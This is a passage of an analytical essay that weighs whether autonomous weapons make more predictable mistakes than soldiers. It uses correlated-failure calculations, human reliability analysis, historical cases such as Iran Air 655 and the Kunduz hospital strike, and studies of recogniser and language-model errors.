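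The concession is limited, because Bogosian was writing about hostile inputs to machines that did not yet exist, and probably meant that an enemy would not find a reliable way to misuse them. A weapon that rejected every unlawful order would be highly predictable, but it is hard to know beforehand that a weapon will reject an order nobody has yet thought of sending.

### Six premises

None of these writers gives a complete argument that machine mistakes are more predictable than human ones. The argument below combines their remarks with common claims about software.

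1. A machine does the same thing whenever the conditions are the same.
2. It does not get tired, frightened or angry.
3. Its errors are therefore systematic, so they recur whenever the same conditions recur.
4. Testers can find systematic errors before anyone uses the weapon in war.
5. Once engineers have corrected an error, they can send the correction to every copy.
6. Human errors lack these features.

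Without its last premise, the argument shows at most that machine mistakes are predictable, not that they are more predictable than a soldier's.

### The same answer in the same conditions

A typical image recogniser that has stopped learning will give the same answer when it gets the same image again, and so will its copies in other drones, a consistency that no soldier can guarantee. Weapons with narrow tasks come close to this consistency in practice. Conroy (2024), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, gives the example of close-in weapon systems, the automatic guns that defend warships against incoming missiles. Engineers can make such weapons highly reliable within a narrow range of behaviour, although Conroy warns that systems based on machine learning can be very unreliable.

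A recogniser that always gives the same image the same score can still make unpredictable mistakes, because in a land battle the camera hardly ever captures the same image twice. A second later the vehicle has turned slightly, the sun has gone behind a cloud or the drone has dropped three metres. Suppose the drone attacks anything its recogniser scores at 0.90 or higher as a tank. A lorry with a long load might score 0.89 in one frame and 0.91 in the next. The commander can't predict whether the drone will attack the lorry, because that depends on which frame it uses.

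Supporters can fall back on a weaker claim, that a machine behaves similarly in similar conditions. Commanders need this to be true, but it doesn't follow from the fact that software gives the same output for the same input. Testers have to find out by experiment which changes in conditions affect a particular recogniser. Soldiers also behave similarly in similar conditions, at least to some extent, so deciding which is more predictable requires measuring both.

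Some AI systems can give different answers to the same input. A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next word, or piece of a word, from a weighted list of candidates, so a second run may produce a different answer. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, had language models read the opening rounds of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and work out which of two conventions each player used for hints. They collected four answers per game from each model. When one answer from GPT-5.4-mini was wrong about a player who had received a hint, the other three were all wrong about that player only 41% of the time. For Claude Opus 5.5, a more accurate model, the figure was 78%.

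Developers can often switch off the random draw. That makes the answers more repeatable, but it doesn't help with the lorry, whose image keeps changing. It also does little for an agentic system that chooses its own sources, because it may read different reports when given the same order on different days.

### No fatigue, fear or anger

The argument for machines that don't panic is clearest when soldiers come under fire. The United States argued in 2018 that troops who must shoot back immediately have less time to take precautions for civilians, and that sending robots ahead gives troops distance and time. Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* gives the example of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which people shot down with a weapon under human control. It argues that a modern autonomous weapon could have identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner in 50 milliseconds by querying it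 electronically.

Both examples are about making fewer mistakes. To argue that calm also makes machines more predictable, a supporter has to add that soldiers' actions have hidden emotional causes and machines' actions don't. Two soldiers on the same street may react differently to the same man with a shovel because one has slept and the other has just lost a friend, and their commander may know neither fact.

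A military AI system's condition does change as its lens gets dirty, its processor overheats or its map goes out of date. Supporters of the argument reasonably reply that engineers can measure and record most of these changes, whereas nobody can measure a soldier's anger in the same way.

Fatigue can make soldiers' errors both more frequent and easier to predict. A soldier might misidentify 2% of targets when rested and 10% after thirty hours awake, but the commander can count the hours and send the soldier to bed. A machine that errs 3% of the time at every hour may make fewer mistakes overall, but the commander can't use the hours to predict when they are more likely. So the fact that machines don't tire supports the case for their predictability only if fatigue affects soldiers in ways that commanders can't see or allow for.

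A machine that behaves consistently can also surprise the people around it. Lewis described a study that found self-driving cars were five times more likely to crash than conventional cars, although they were never at fault. They followed the rules of the road strictly and failed to anticipate how badly humans drive. Lewis concluded that designing weapons to follow the law of war is necessary but not enough to prevent accidental casualties.

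### From steady behaviour to systematic error

The best reason to call a machine's mistakes systematic is that engineers can replay them. If a drone has stored its camera images, engineers can run them through the same software, watch the error happen again, and change one thing at a time, such as the brightness, the dust or the vehicle's angle, until it disappears. Nobody can put a soldier back in exactly the same situation to do this. In 2019, the United States made the related suggestion that weapons could log their own operation and flag unusual uses for review, as banks flag suspicious payments.

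But engineers may be able to reproduce an error exactly even if it follows no pattern that a commander can use. If each of the machine's errors in dust depends on some obscure combination of shadow, angle and background, reproducing them all will not help the commander predict whether it will err in the next dusty scene. "Systematic" has to mean that errors occur in conditions people can recognise in advance. Whether trained systems err in this way has to be tested, because it does not follow from the software being repeatable.

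People may also fail to recognise those conditions because they would not make mistakes in them themselves. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* (2015) describes hypothetical self-driving cars that cut road deaths by 90%, but a human driver could easily have prevented the remaining deaths. People's own driving experience would be a poor guide to when such cars would fail.

Replaying a failure is valuable because it lets engineers investigate a machine's mistakes unusually well, but it helps them foresee a mistake only if something similar has already happened in a test or in use.

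### Finding the errors in testing

The supporters' argument therefore depends on finding the failures in testing first. When an error is common in some condition, a few trials in that condition will usually reveal it. If a recogniser gets 36% of dusty scenes wrong, the chance of at least one error in ten independently chosen dusty scenes is 1 − 0.64¹⁰, or about 99%. Testers can also run a recogniser on a million images overnight, and repeat dangerous situations in a simulator without risking anyone's life.

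The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US government panel with Work as its vice chairman, relied heavily on testing. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commission judged that "properly designed and tested" weapons can comply with the law of war if a human authorises their use, and that existing Pentagon procedures can ensure that American weapons are safe and reliable.

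But if none of the test scenes contains dust, testers won't find the dust problem, no matter how many scenes they run. Defense One makes the general point that testers "can only harden a system against known risks". Supporters can answer that testers don't have to guess each flaw, because they can vary the weather, light and terrain at random and see what goes wrong. This widens the search considerably, but only across the conditions testers thought to vary, and an enemy will look for others.

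The premise also depends on who does the testing. The commission found little evidence that America's competitors have procedures as rigorous as its own, so even by the commission's account the argument covers only some of the world's autonomous weapons. Testers must also decide when a system is predictable enough to stop testing. Conroy points out that this threshold is likely to be subjective and may change with an organisation's military objectives; two armies could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same test results.

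### One correction for every copy

The United States noted in 2019 that software updates could improve a weapon's ability to avoid civilian casualties. This may be the argument's most attractive premise. If recognition software mistakes a certain kind of farm machine, seen from the air, for a rocket launcher, engineers can correct the software once and install the new version everywhere. An army that wants 10,000 soldiers to avoid the same mistake has to teach each of them, some of whom will forget, and then teach next year's recruits.

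A correction can also introduce errors. Suppose that engineers retrain the machine from the dust example on dusty images. This halves its error rate in dust to 18% but raises its error rate in clear air from 0.4% to 3%. In the same 100 dusty and 900 clear scenes, it will now make 18 + 27 = 45 errors instead of 40, and the update will spread this higher overall error rate to every machine that receives it. The engineers can reduce this risk by retesting the whole system and sending the update to a few units first, but this takes time.

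An update also cannot fix weapons that operators can no longer reach. Scharre notes that operators who discover a fault in the Harpy can stop launching more but may be unable to recall those already in the air, which can fly for more than two and a half hours.

The main objection is that a flaw reaches every copy too, usually before anyone knows about it. Scharre's worst case is mass fratricide, in which large numbers of autonomous weapons turn on friendly forces at the same time because of a software error, an enemy's trick or an unforeseen feature of the surroundings. These weapons could fail less often than weapons under human control and still be more dangerous, because they might all fail at once. Soldiers, by contrast, "tend to be idiosyncratic", Scharre writes. One person's mistake can kill many people, but thousands of people across a battlefield are very unlikely to make exactly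 the same mistake in the same way.

### Two hundred drones

A short calculation shows how much difference a shared flaw makes. Let N be the number of drones launched in a day, and p the chance that any one of them attacks a wrong target. Let r be the correlation between the failures of two drones. It is 0 if one drone's failure says nothing about another's, and 1 if they always fail together. The variance of the daily number of failures is then

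Variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

The formula adds two kinds of variation. Each drone alone contributes p(1 − p), which gives Np(1 − p) for all N drones. Each drone also shares some of its variation with the N − 1 others, and each of these N(N − 1) pairings adds r × p(1 − p). If r is above 0, the pairings soon account for most of the total as N increases, because their number grows roughly with the square of N.

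If 200 drones each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day, the expected number of wrong attacks is two a day however correlated the failures are, but the standard deviation varies greatly with the correlation.

| Correlation | Expected wrong attacks | Standard deviation | A pattern that would produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.4 | Each drone fails or succeeds independently |
| 0.1 | 2 | 6.4 | On about 9% of days, some condition gives every drone an 11% chance of failure; on other days none fails |
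| 1 | 2 | 19.9 | On 1% of days all 200 fail; on other days none does |

In the pattern shown, even a correlation of 0.1 means about 22 wrong attacks on a bad day. Using more drones doesn't remove this variation. If 20,000 drones made mistakes independently, the army would expect 200 wrong attacks a day with a standard deviation of only 14, so the daily total would be quite predictable. With a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation would be about 630, more than three times the expected number.

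If the army knows which condition triggers the drones' shared flaw, it can ground them all whenever that condition occurs, and engineers can correct every drone at once. If it doesn't know, the total number of errors is harder to predict for 200 drones that share the flaw than for 200 that err independently, because the flaw can make them all err at the same time.

Shared failure is better than independent failure for some purposes. If a single wrong attack would be a disaster, for example because it might start a war, the army needs as few days as possible with any wrong attack. At least one wrong attack happens on 87% of days (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) if the drones fail independently, but on only 1% if they all fail together. An army that fears one provocative incident might therefore prefer shared failures. It would want independent failures if it were more worried about losing a whole brigade to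 its own drones.

### Mixing designs

An army could reduce the risk of many drones failing together by buying recognisers from several developers who used different training data, and spreading them through the fleet. Suppose it has ten designs with 20 drones each, and that drones of one design always fail together but the designs fail independently. The expected number of wrong attacks is still two a day, but the standard deviation falls from 19.9 to 6.3, and a flaw in one design affects at most 20 drones. An enemy who finds a trick that fools one design may need different tricks for the rest.

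An army that uses ten different systems loses some of what made machines attractive. It must test all ten, so each may get less attention, and correcting one will not fix the other nine.

It could instead put two different recognisers in each drone and attack only when both identify a target. Beaumaster and Schrater calculate the effect of combining two judgements that are each wrong 20% of the time. If the errors are independent, both are wrong 4% of the time, but if they are fully shared, both are wrong 20% of the time and the second judgement adds no protection. Requiring agreement also makes a drone miss more targets. If each recogniser independently overlooks 20% of real tanks, the drone will overlook 36% of them.

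The argument therefore depends on whether different AI models make different mistakes. Beaumaster and Schrater tested this with their Hanabi games, in which three observers had to read each teammate. Among teammates who had received a hint, GPT-5.4-mini misread 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 misread 11%. If three copies of a model erred independently, all three would be wrong about the same teammate 3.4% of the time for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.15% for Opus 5.5. The actual figures were 16% and 9%. Three copies of GPT-5.4-mini were equivalent to 1.64 independent observers, and three copies of Opus 5.5 to only 1.11. Opus 5.5 made far fewer scattered errors than GPT-5.4-mini, but the errors shared by all three copies fell much less. Having Opus 5.5 reason at maximum effort used 13 times as many tokens and barely changed this result.

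Mixing models reduced shared mistakes slightly. The members of teams drawn from four Claude models all misread a hinted teammate 7.5% of the time, against 9.0% for three copies of Opus 5.5, even though the mixed teams' members were less accurate on average. If their errors had been independent, the mixed teams' figure would have been about 0.5%. Teams drawn from three Claude models and GPT-5.4-mini also failed together 7.5% of the time, so adding a model from another company did not remove the problem. Most of the shared error came from games in which the teammate was hard for every model to read.

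These were language models interpreting a card game, so the numbers can't be transferred to drones looking for tanks, but the mechanism could be. A tank half hidden behind a burning lorry may be difficult for any camera-based recogniser, whoever trained it. Beaumaster and Schrater point to the same effect in earlier research on ordinary software, where independently written programs failed together because some inputs were harder than others. A second design is likely to give more protection if it uses a different sensor, such as radar, than if it runs different software on the same image.

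### What human errors are supposed to lack

The remaining premise compares machines with people, and the best case for it draws on all the points above. An army can't replay a soldier's decision, test the soldier in a million scenes or install a correction overnight, and two soldiers with the same training may still do different things.

Some of the strongest defences of autonomous weapons undermine the premise that human mistakes are less predictable. Heller's argument rests on decades of psychological research into the biases that distort human decisions. Psychologists could hardly have documented so many biases if human mistakes followed no pattern. The Quillette article calls human weaknesses in combat "well-documented and largely consistent". The article presents this as a criticism, since technology keeps improving while people stay the same, but commanders can learn to expect weaknesses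 that don't change.

Bogosian's account also makes soldiers sound less idiosyncratic than Scharre's does. Soldiers memorise their rules of engagement, which Bogosian calls an algorithm for deciding when they may use deadly force. In an artillery attack, an observer requests fire, a fire direction centre checks the coordinates for the risk to civilians and friendly troops, and a gun crew carries out the order. Each person follows a procedure, and when innocent people die, the blame often falls on the commander who had the wrong procedures in place. For centuries, armies have drilled soldiers partly to make them behave alike.

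A supporter can reply that patterns in a population don't predict what an individual will do. Psychologists may know that people under stress tend to see what they expect, but not which sentry will fire by mistake tonight. That is true, but a commander who knows a recogniser's error rate in dust can't tell which objects it will misidentify either. In both cases, how much a commander can foresee depends on how strongly errors correlate with observable conditions, and only evidence about actual soldiers can show how predictable their mistakes are.

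Human errors are not fully independent either. Beaumaster and Schrater analysed data from people who labelled photographs, judged emotions in video clips and forecast world events. Three people were all wrong about the same photograph 39 times as often as independent judges of equal accuracy would have been. For emotions and forecasts, it was 2.7 times as often. As with the models, this is in large part because some questions are hard for everyone.

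Forecasters who had received the same training shared no more errors than those with different training. But pairs on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. Teams may not have formed at random, so the cause is uncertain, but the result suggests that shared information may do more than shared training to make people err alike. Two hundred soldiers who each watch a different street may make mistakes almost as independently as Scharre describes. If headquarters tells all of them that enemy fighters have dressed as farmers, they may err much more like two hundred copies of the same drone.

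## How predictable human mistakes in war are

Engineers, psychologists and military investigators have studied human errors for decades and found many patterns in them. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders think human mistakes are easier to anticipate than those of AI. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025), they argue that life experience lets people guess when and where others will go wrong. People make most of their errors at the edge of their knowledge, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too. They make more errors when they are tired or distracted, and when they are out of their depth, they often say they don't know the answer.

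Institutions have built precautions around these patterns. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long. Hospital staff mark the patient's limb before surgery so that the surgeon operates on the right one, and they count the instruments so that none are left inside the body. These precautions work even if nobody knows which dealer or surgeon will make a mistake.

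Schneier and Sanders offer examples rather than measurements, and most come from orderly workplaces. A casino manager knows how long each dealer has been at the table and can bring in another, but an officer leading a platoon up a mountain may know that the soldiers are exhausted and have nobody to replace them.

### Calculating the chance of an error

Designers of nuclear power stations need to know how often operators will make mistakes, and they estimate this with human reliability analysis. One widely used method is HEART, which J. C. Williams introduced in 1986. The analyst starts with a base probability of error for the type of task, then lists the conditions that make errors more likely. Each condition has a maximum multiplier. Since a condition may be only partly present, the analyst also judges its share on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculates

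factor = (maximum multiplier − 1) × share + 1

The estimated probability of error is the base probability multiplied by the factor for each condition, which is 1 if the condition is absent.

In a standard published example, a plant operator has to follow a procedure to close off a bypass pipe. The base probability of error for this type of task is three in 1,000. But the operator is inexperienced, has to act against habit, and underestimates the danger. There is also pressure to keep the plant running, and rumours of closure have hurt morale.

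| Condition | Maximum multiplier | Share present | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperience | 3 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Technique opposite to habit | 6 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Misjudged risk | 4 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| Conflicting objectives | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Low morale | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.12 |

The result is 0.003 × 1.8 × 6.0 × 3.4 × 2.2 × 1.12, or about 0.27, so the operator will probably fail about once in four attempts. The procedure is probably the first thing to fix, because one that agreed with the operator's habits would cut the estimate to about 0.045.

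HEART's two largest multipliers are for conditions that fit combat well. Unfamiliarity with a rare but important situation can multiply the chance of error by up to 17, and a shortage of time to notice and correct mistakes can multiply it by up to 11. Strong emotional stress multiplies it by at most 1.3.

In 1997, Barry Kirwan and colleagues tested HEART and two similar methods by asking 30 practising analysts to estimate the probabilities of 30 errors whose real frequencies were known. Of the estimates, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value and 38% were within a factor of three. When the analysts were wrong, they usually overestimated the probability of an error.

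An estimate within a factor of ten is enough to tell a dangerous task from a safe one, but if the true error rate is 1%, any estimate between 0.1% and 10% counts as a success. The analysts were also judging work in which nobody was trying to deceive the operator, so estimates would probably be worse for a soldier under fire.

### Different answers to the same case

People with the same training can reach very different decisions from the same facts. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel tested this in *Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (2019) with 234 American and Israeli officers, 289 academics specialising in the law or ethics of war, and 960 members of the American public. Each participant read about an attack on an enemy headquarters and another on a fairly small air base. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians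 is excessive compared with its military value, so the researchers asked how many civilian deaths would be acceptable for each target.

Among the 99 officers who gave a number for the headquarters, the median was 50 deaths. A quarter of these officers would have accepted 30 or fewer, and another quarter 200 or more. A few answers were so large that the average was 11,448. Officers with and without combat experience gave similar answers. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020), the English account of the experiment, concluded that the officers and academics understood the rule in the abstract but could not agree on how to apply it.

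Nobody knows the correct number, so these answers aren't mistakes, but they make behaviour hard to predict. One headquarters might order a strike that another would refuse, and an outsider who didn't know which officer was on duty could not predict the decision.

Information about officers makes their judgements slightly easier to predict. According to CFHU, a Canadian organisation that supports the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, the Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian deaths than the Americans. Political views may matter too. In an experiment with 331 lawyers and legal academics, *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2024) found that judgements about targeted killings varied with the experts' ideology as well as the relevant facts. An army that asked its officers such questions in advance could predict some of their disagreements.

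It is harder to predict when one person will give different answers to the same question. In a 2012 study, Bradford Ulery and colleagues retested 72 fingerprint examiners about seven months after an earlier test. The examiners each compared 25 pairs of prints they had already judged, and they repeated about 90% of their earlier decisions. They repeated their errors much less often. On the first test, they had declared four false matches among these pairs, and they repeated none of them. They had also wrongly ruled out some true matches, and they repeated only 30% of those errors.

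This is some of the best evidence that human errors are irregular. But the examiners changed their minds mainly on certain pairs, and they were less consistent on the pairs they had called difficult, so a laboratory could predict fairly well which comparisons needed a second opinion. It could even get that opinion from the same examiner later, whereas rerunning the same software on the same image would reveal nothing.

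### The airliner over the Strait of Hormuz

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the captain had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

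Two errors did most to convince the crew that the airliner was an enemy. An operator checking the plane's identification signal left his equipment aimed at the airport for almost 90 seconds after the plane had departed. The equipment picked up a military code, perhaps from an aircraft on the ground, and the operator reported an F-14 fighter. Another man then reported several times that the plane was descending towards the ship. In fact it climbed throughout the flight, and the crew's own radio warnings to it had given its altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, then 10,000.

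The Navy sent a psychiatrist and a physiologist to find out how trained people could misread correct data. They suggested the cause was "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is already convinced of what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit that belief.

Planners could have foreseen this kind of accident. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's air traffic centre in one week that July, and American ships had poor information about airline schedules. On 8 June another American warship, USS Halyburton, had ordered a British Airways flight to change course and sent it into a near miss with a second airliner. The large screens on the Vincennes didn't show altitude, so officers had to read it from a smaller display. The ship had also never been in combat, and its crew had very little time. Unfamiliar situations and shortage of time have the two largest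 multipliers in HEART.

Predicting the particular error would have been much harder. In the month before the attack, American ships in the region had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military planes and only two were airliners. A forecaster who knew only this record would have been confident that the next aircraft challenged was military. Recent intelligence also made a military aircraft seem more likely, since Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas and the Navy had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday.

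Someone with time to study the ship's own data would have made a better forecast. The combat system, Aegis, had tracked the climb correctly and had recorded no military code for the plane. The investigators thought that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone. (The system did not identify types of aircraft, so the people using it still had to decide what the data meant.)

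People often cite USS Sides, a nearby frigate, as proof that another crew could identify the plane correctly. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) says the Sides correctly identified it as a civilian flight using less advanced radar. The official findings are less clear. Two crew members recalled recognising a pilgrim flight and reporting it, but the officer concerned did not remember hearing this. The captain of the Sides judged the plane harmless partly because of its path past his own ship and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. The two captains were therefore judging somewhat different dangers, and the Sides was not in a gunfight.

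Senior officers had second-by-second recordings but still disagreed about which error mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last report that the plane was descending might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that this report had been decisive. Nobody could test this by replaying the captain's decision without the report.

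### The hospital in Kunduz

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people (Garamone, *Centcom Commander*, 2016). According to U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016), the crew meant to hit an insurgent-controlled site about 400 metres away. Neither the crew nor the troops they were supporting realised that the aircraft was firing on a hospital. The investigators blamed human errors made worse by process and equipment failures, and said that fatigue and the pace of operations had contributed.

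Many of the warning signs were present before the attack. Defense One's *Kunduz Investigation Blames Aircrew, SOF Commander, Computers* (2015) reports that the American special forces had been in heavy fighting for five days, longer than they expected, and that MSF had given its coordinates to US headquarters before the battle. But Spokane Public Radio's *Attack on MSF Hospital a Tragic but Avoidable Accident, Pentagon Finds* (2015) reports that the gunship's crew did not know where the hospital was, although some American officials did.

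Anyone who knew where the hospital was and where the gunship was aiming could have predicted the mistake with near certainty. Any planner could also have foreseen that a tired crew without a list of protected buildings might attack one. Predicting that this crew would attack this building that night would have been much harder. PBS's *Punishments but No Criminal Charges in U.S. Attack on Hospital* reports that the ground commander justified the attack as self-defence, but that investigators called it "a disproportional response to a threat that did not exist".

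The military aimed its corrections at the general kind of error. Commanders had staff load the list of protected sites into aircraft before take-off, so that crews would depend less on radio messages in flight. They also gave more than 9,000 people extra training on the rules for using force. These steps could protect a school or a mosque as well as a hospital, even though nobody knows which one the next crew will misidentify.

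### A Ranger platoon in the mountains

Important information was missing in the Kunduz attack, but in August 2009 an American platoon leader seemed to have plenty of information and still made the wrong decision. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading Army Rangers through a 27-hour battle in the Afghan mountains. After twenty hours they had taken several casualties and climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Intercepted radio messages indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and getting closer. Ramos's snipers then reported enemy movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they attacked the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded.

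Exhaustion, smoke and three platoons on one ridgeline made friendly fire an obvious danger. But nobody admitted to not knowing, which Schneier and Sanders describe as a useful signal. All the sources agreed, which made Ramos more confident in a wrong answer. Their agreement may have been weaker evidence than it seemed, because soldiers who have just heard that the enemy is close are more likely to see enemies. The snipers and the gunners could easily have made the same error for that reason.

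Ramos thinks AI that combined the sensor data and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. Ramos would still leave the decision to a person, arguing that software cannot judge intent in the confusion of close combat, for example whether a child crouching by a road is playing or planting a bomb. One officer's memory of a single decision seventeen years earlier can't settle that question. It is more useful as an example of how people make mistakes than as evidence of how often they make them.

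### Causes of civilian deaths

Misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan, according to Lewis's CNA paper. In one case it describes, from Kunar province in 2011, soldiers at an observation post had been attacked every day for a week. They saw people digging and moving rocks on a nearby ridge, one of them apparently with a weapon slung across the back. The soldiers attacked, killing one girl and wounding four other children. The children had been cutting grass for their animals with metal sickles.

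Expectation also misled two American pilots near Basra in 2003. They noticed orange on some vehicles and wondered whether it was a friendly marking. When their controller told them no friendly forces were nearby, they decided the orange objects were rockets, the kind of target they expected to find. The vehicles were British, and the attack killed one soldier. Friendly fire caused 19 of the 109 American casualties (17%) in the major combat phase of that war.

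Lewis chose these cases to illustrate human fallibility, so we can't use them to estimate what share of errors comes from false expectations. Expecting an attack also helps soldiers recognise real attacks. Still, the soldiers in Kunar, the pilots near Basra and the crew of the Vincennes made much the same kind of mistake, despite having very different equipment.

Commanders have used such patterns to reduce civilian deaths. After the invasion of Iraq, many of the deaths occurred at checkpoints and around convoys, where soldiers fired at vehicles they took for threats. American forces introduced new guidance and tactics in 2005, and these deaths became less common but continued. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan studied normal daily life in an area before operations, so that soldiers would be less likely to mistake it for hostile activity. It also placed snipers in advance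 to reduce the need for artillery and air strikes. The force caused fewer civilian casualties over time, with no apparent increase in its own losses or reduction in its effectiveness.

Lewis attributes much of this improvement to moving decisions out of the heat of the moment. Other things also changed during the war, so the new procedures may not explain all of it. But commanders could hardly have designed them if the errors had followed no pattern. An army can also learn much more slowly than software can be updated. American forces did not apply the lessons of 2005 in Iraq when they faced the same problem in Afghanistan.

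### Deliberate crimes

Deliberate crimes are not mistakes, and Central Command made a similar distinction after Kunduz. The American commander in Afghanistan concluded that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict, but investigators did not call their failures a war crime. Central Command said that label is typically reserved for intentional acts.

Crimes also have to be predicted differently. A better map might have saved the hospital, but it won't stop a soldier who already knows the people in front of him are civilians. Anger is a more useful warning sign. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, about 10% of soldiers and marines admitted to mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated civilians as those with low levels.

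### What a commander can forecast

For commanders, the most predictable aspect of human mistakes is their form. Tired people who expect an attack will sometimes mistake a farm tool or an airliner for a threat, and crews will sometimes hit protected buildings they haven't been told about. Militaries have known this long enough to train for it. After Flight 655 was shot down, investigators proposed exercises in which some target drones would fly like airliners.

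Forecasts of how often people will err are much rougher. Human reliability analysis often gets within a factor of ten for industrial tasks, but armies rarely have the data to do as well in combat. Lewis's figure for misidentification is a share of casualties, so it doesn't show how often soldiers misidentify people. Calculating that rate would also require a count of the times soldiers correctly recognised a civilian and held their fire. Without such a count, commanders can sometimes tell whether accidents are becoming more or less common, but not how many to expect per thousand decisions.

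Predicting when a particular mistake will happen is even harder. Fatigue, lack of time and recent attacks all raise the risk, but they are so common in war that stopping whenever they appeared would mean stopping most operations. Most tired crews do not attack a hospital, so these factors are more useful for deciding when to require a second check than for predicting which crew will make a mistake.

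How much harm a mistake does depends heavily on the weapon and who is in front of it. Similar confusion wounded two Rangers on a ridge in one case and killed 290 people in an airliner in another. A commander can estimate the most damage one crew could do before somebody stops it. Other crews are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment unless they rely on the same false report.

The premise that human errors lack the features of machine errors is therefore only partly true. People make systematic errors in conditions that others can recognise and prepare for. But they are less likely than a fixed program to repeat an error exactly, and their errors take longer to correct.

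## How predictable the mistakes of trained AI systems are

When a program with written rules makes a mistake, engineers can look for the rule that caused it. For example, an anti-radar weapon might attack a weather station because the station's radar uses a frequency on the weapon's target list. Engineers can find that entry, check which other civilian radars use the frequency, and predict the weapon's next mistakes of this kind without flying it again. They can't do this with a trained recogniser, because nobody can read what it learned as a list of rules.

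### Cues that nobody chose

Training strengthens any cue that leads to the right labels, even one that has nothing to do with the object. Suppose an army collects photographs of 1,000 tanks and 1,000 lorries. The tanks were on exercise, so 95% of them are in mud, while 95% of the lorries are on tarmac. A recogniser that used only the ground would label 95% of the photographs correctly. It would do just as well on new photographs from the same exercise, so an ordinary test would not expose the problem. In a town where half the tanks and half the lorries are in mud, it would be right half the time.

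Distribution shift can expose a system's reliance on a cue in this way without any change to the software. Anyone who knew about the mud could have predicted the drop in accuracy, but the developers had no reason to look for it. The Marines fooled DARPA's detector with somersaults and a cardboard box, apparently because it had come to depend on the look of a walking person.

Armies can't easily avoid such shifts. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes Holland Michel's argument that battlefields will always vary more than the limited data developers use to build and check a system. Enemies also change battlefield conditions on purpose, and developers can't collect photographs of future battles.

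### Cats, dogs and tumours

A civilian experiment illustrates the resulting errors. In *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) trained a recogniser on a standard collection of 7,393 photographs of cats and dogs, then tested it on 18,500 photographs from the web. It chose the correct breed from 37 options 76.9% of the time. Of its 4,280 mistakes, 1,843 (43%) confused a cat with a dog. The web photographs were probably also harder to classify, so the change of source may not explain all of these errors.

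People who can't tell a husky from a malamute still know that both are dogs. The recogniser had no similar safeguard against absurd mistakes, because standard training penalises every wrong label equally. A weapon trained this way could confuse two models of enemy tank, which hardly matters, or confuse a tank with a bus. A single accuracy figure would count both mistakes equally.

This may be partly because people mostly recognise things by their shape, while trained image-recognition systems often rely on surface features such as texture. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates also cite research on face recognition in which people's errors mostly came from poor lighting or awkward angles, while programs were more prone to mistake two different people for the same person. A guard who expects a program to make mistakes in dim light, as people do, would therefore be watching for the wrong warning sign.

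Another program can sometimes predict such errors, even when they seem strange to people. The researchers trained two small programs whose only input was the probability the recogniser gave to each breed. One predicted whether the recogniser's answer was wrong, and the other predicted whether the answer belonged to the wrong species. If both predicted an error, the system switched to the most likely breed of the other species. This removed only about 7.7% of the confusions between cats and dogs. On photographs of skin lesions, the same method removed 34.1% of the confusions between benign and malignant lesions.

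The skin photographs came from the same collection as the training images, and the web photographs of animals did not. That fits the idea that a recogniser's own confidence is a poorer guide in unfamiliar conditions, although the two tasks differ in other ways too. A weapon could make simpler use of the alarm, by holding fire whenever the first program suspects an error. In the animal test, 62% of the answers it flagged were wrong, so a weapon with the same record would hold back from many correct attacks as well. (The researchers count every confusion of benign with malignant as a "non-human" error, but they concede that doctors make some of these mistakes too.)

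### Teaching people where a model fails

A commander who can't guess a machine's mistakes from experience with people might still learn them from a description. In 2023, researchers told people which kinds of question GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model, tended to get wrong. This did not help them answer more questions correctly with the model's assistance. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tried to find out why in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*.

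They first checked whether the errors formed patterns worth teaching, and used two measures for each group of similar questions:

coverage = wrong answers in the group ÷ all the model's wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

High coverage means that a pattern accounts for many of the errors, and a high error ratio means that the model fails often enough within the group to justify a warning. Both would be high for the machine that made 36 of its 40 mistakes in dust, with a coverage of 90% and an error ratio of 36 ÷ 64, or 0.56.

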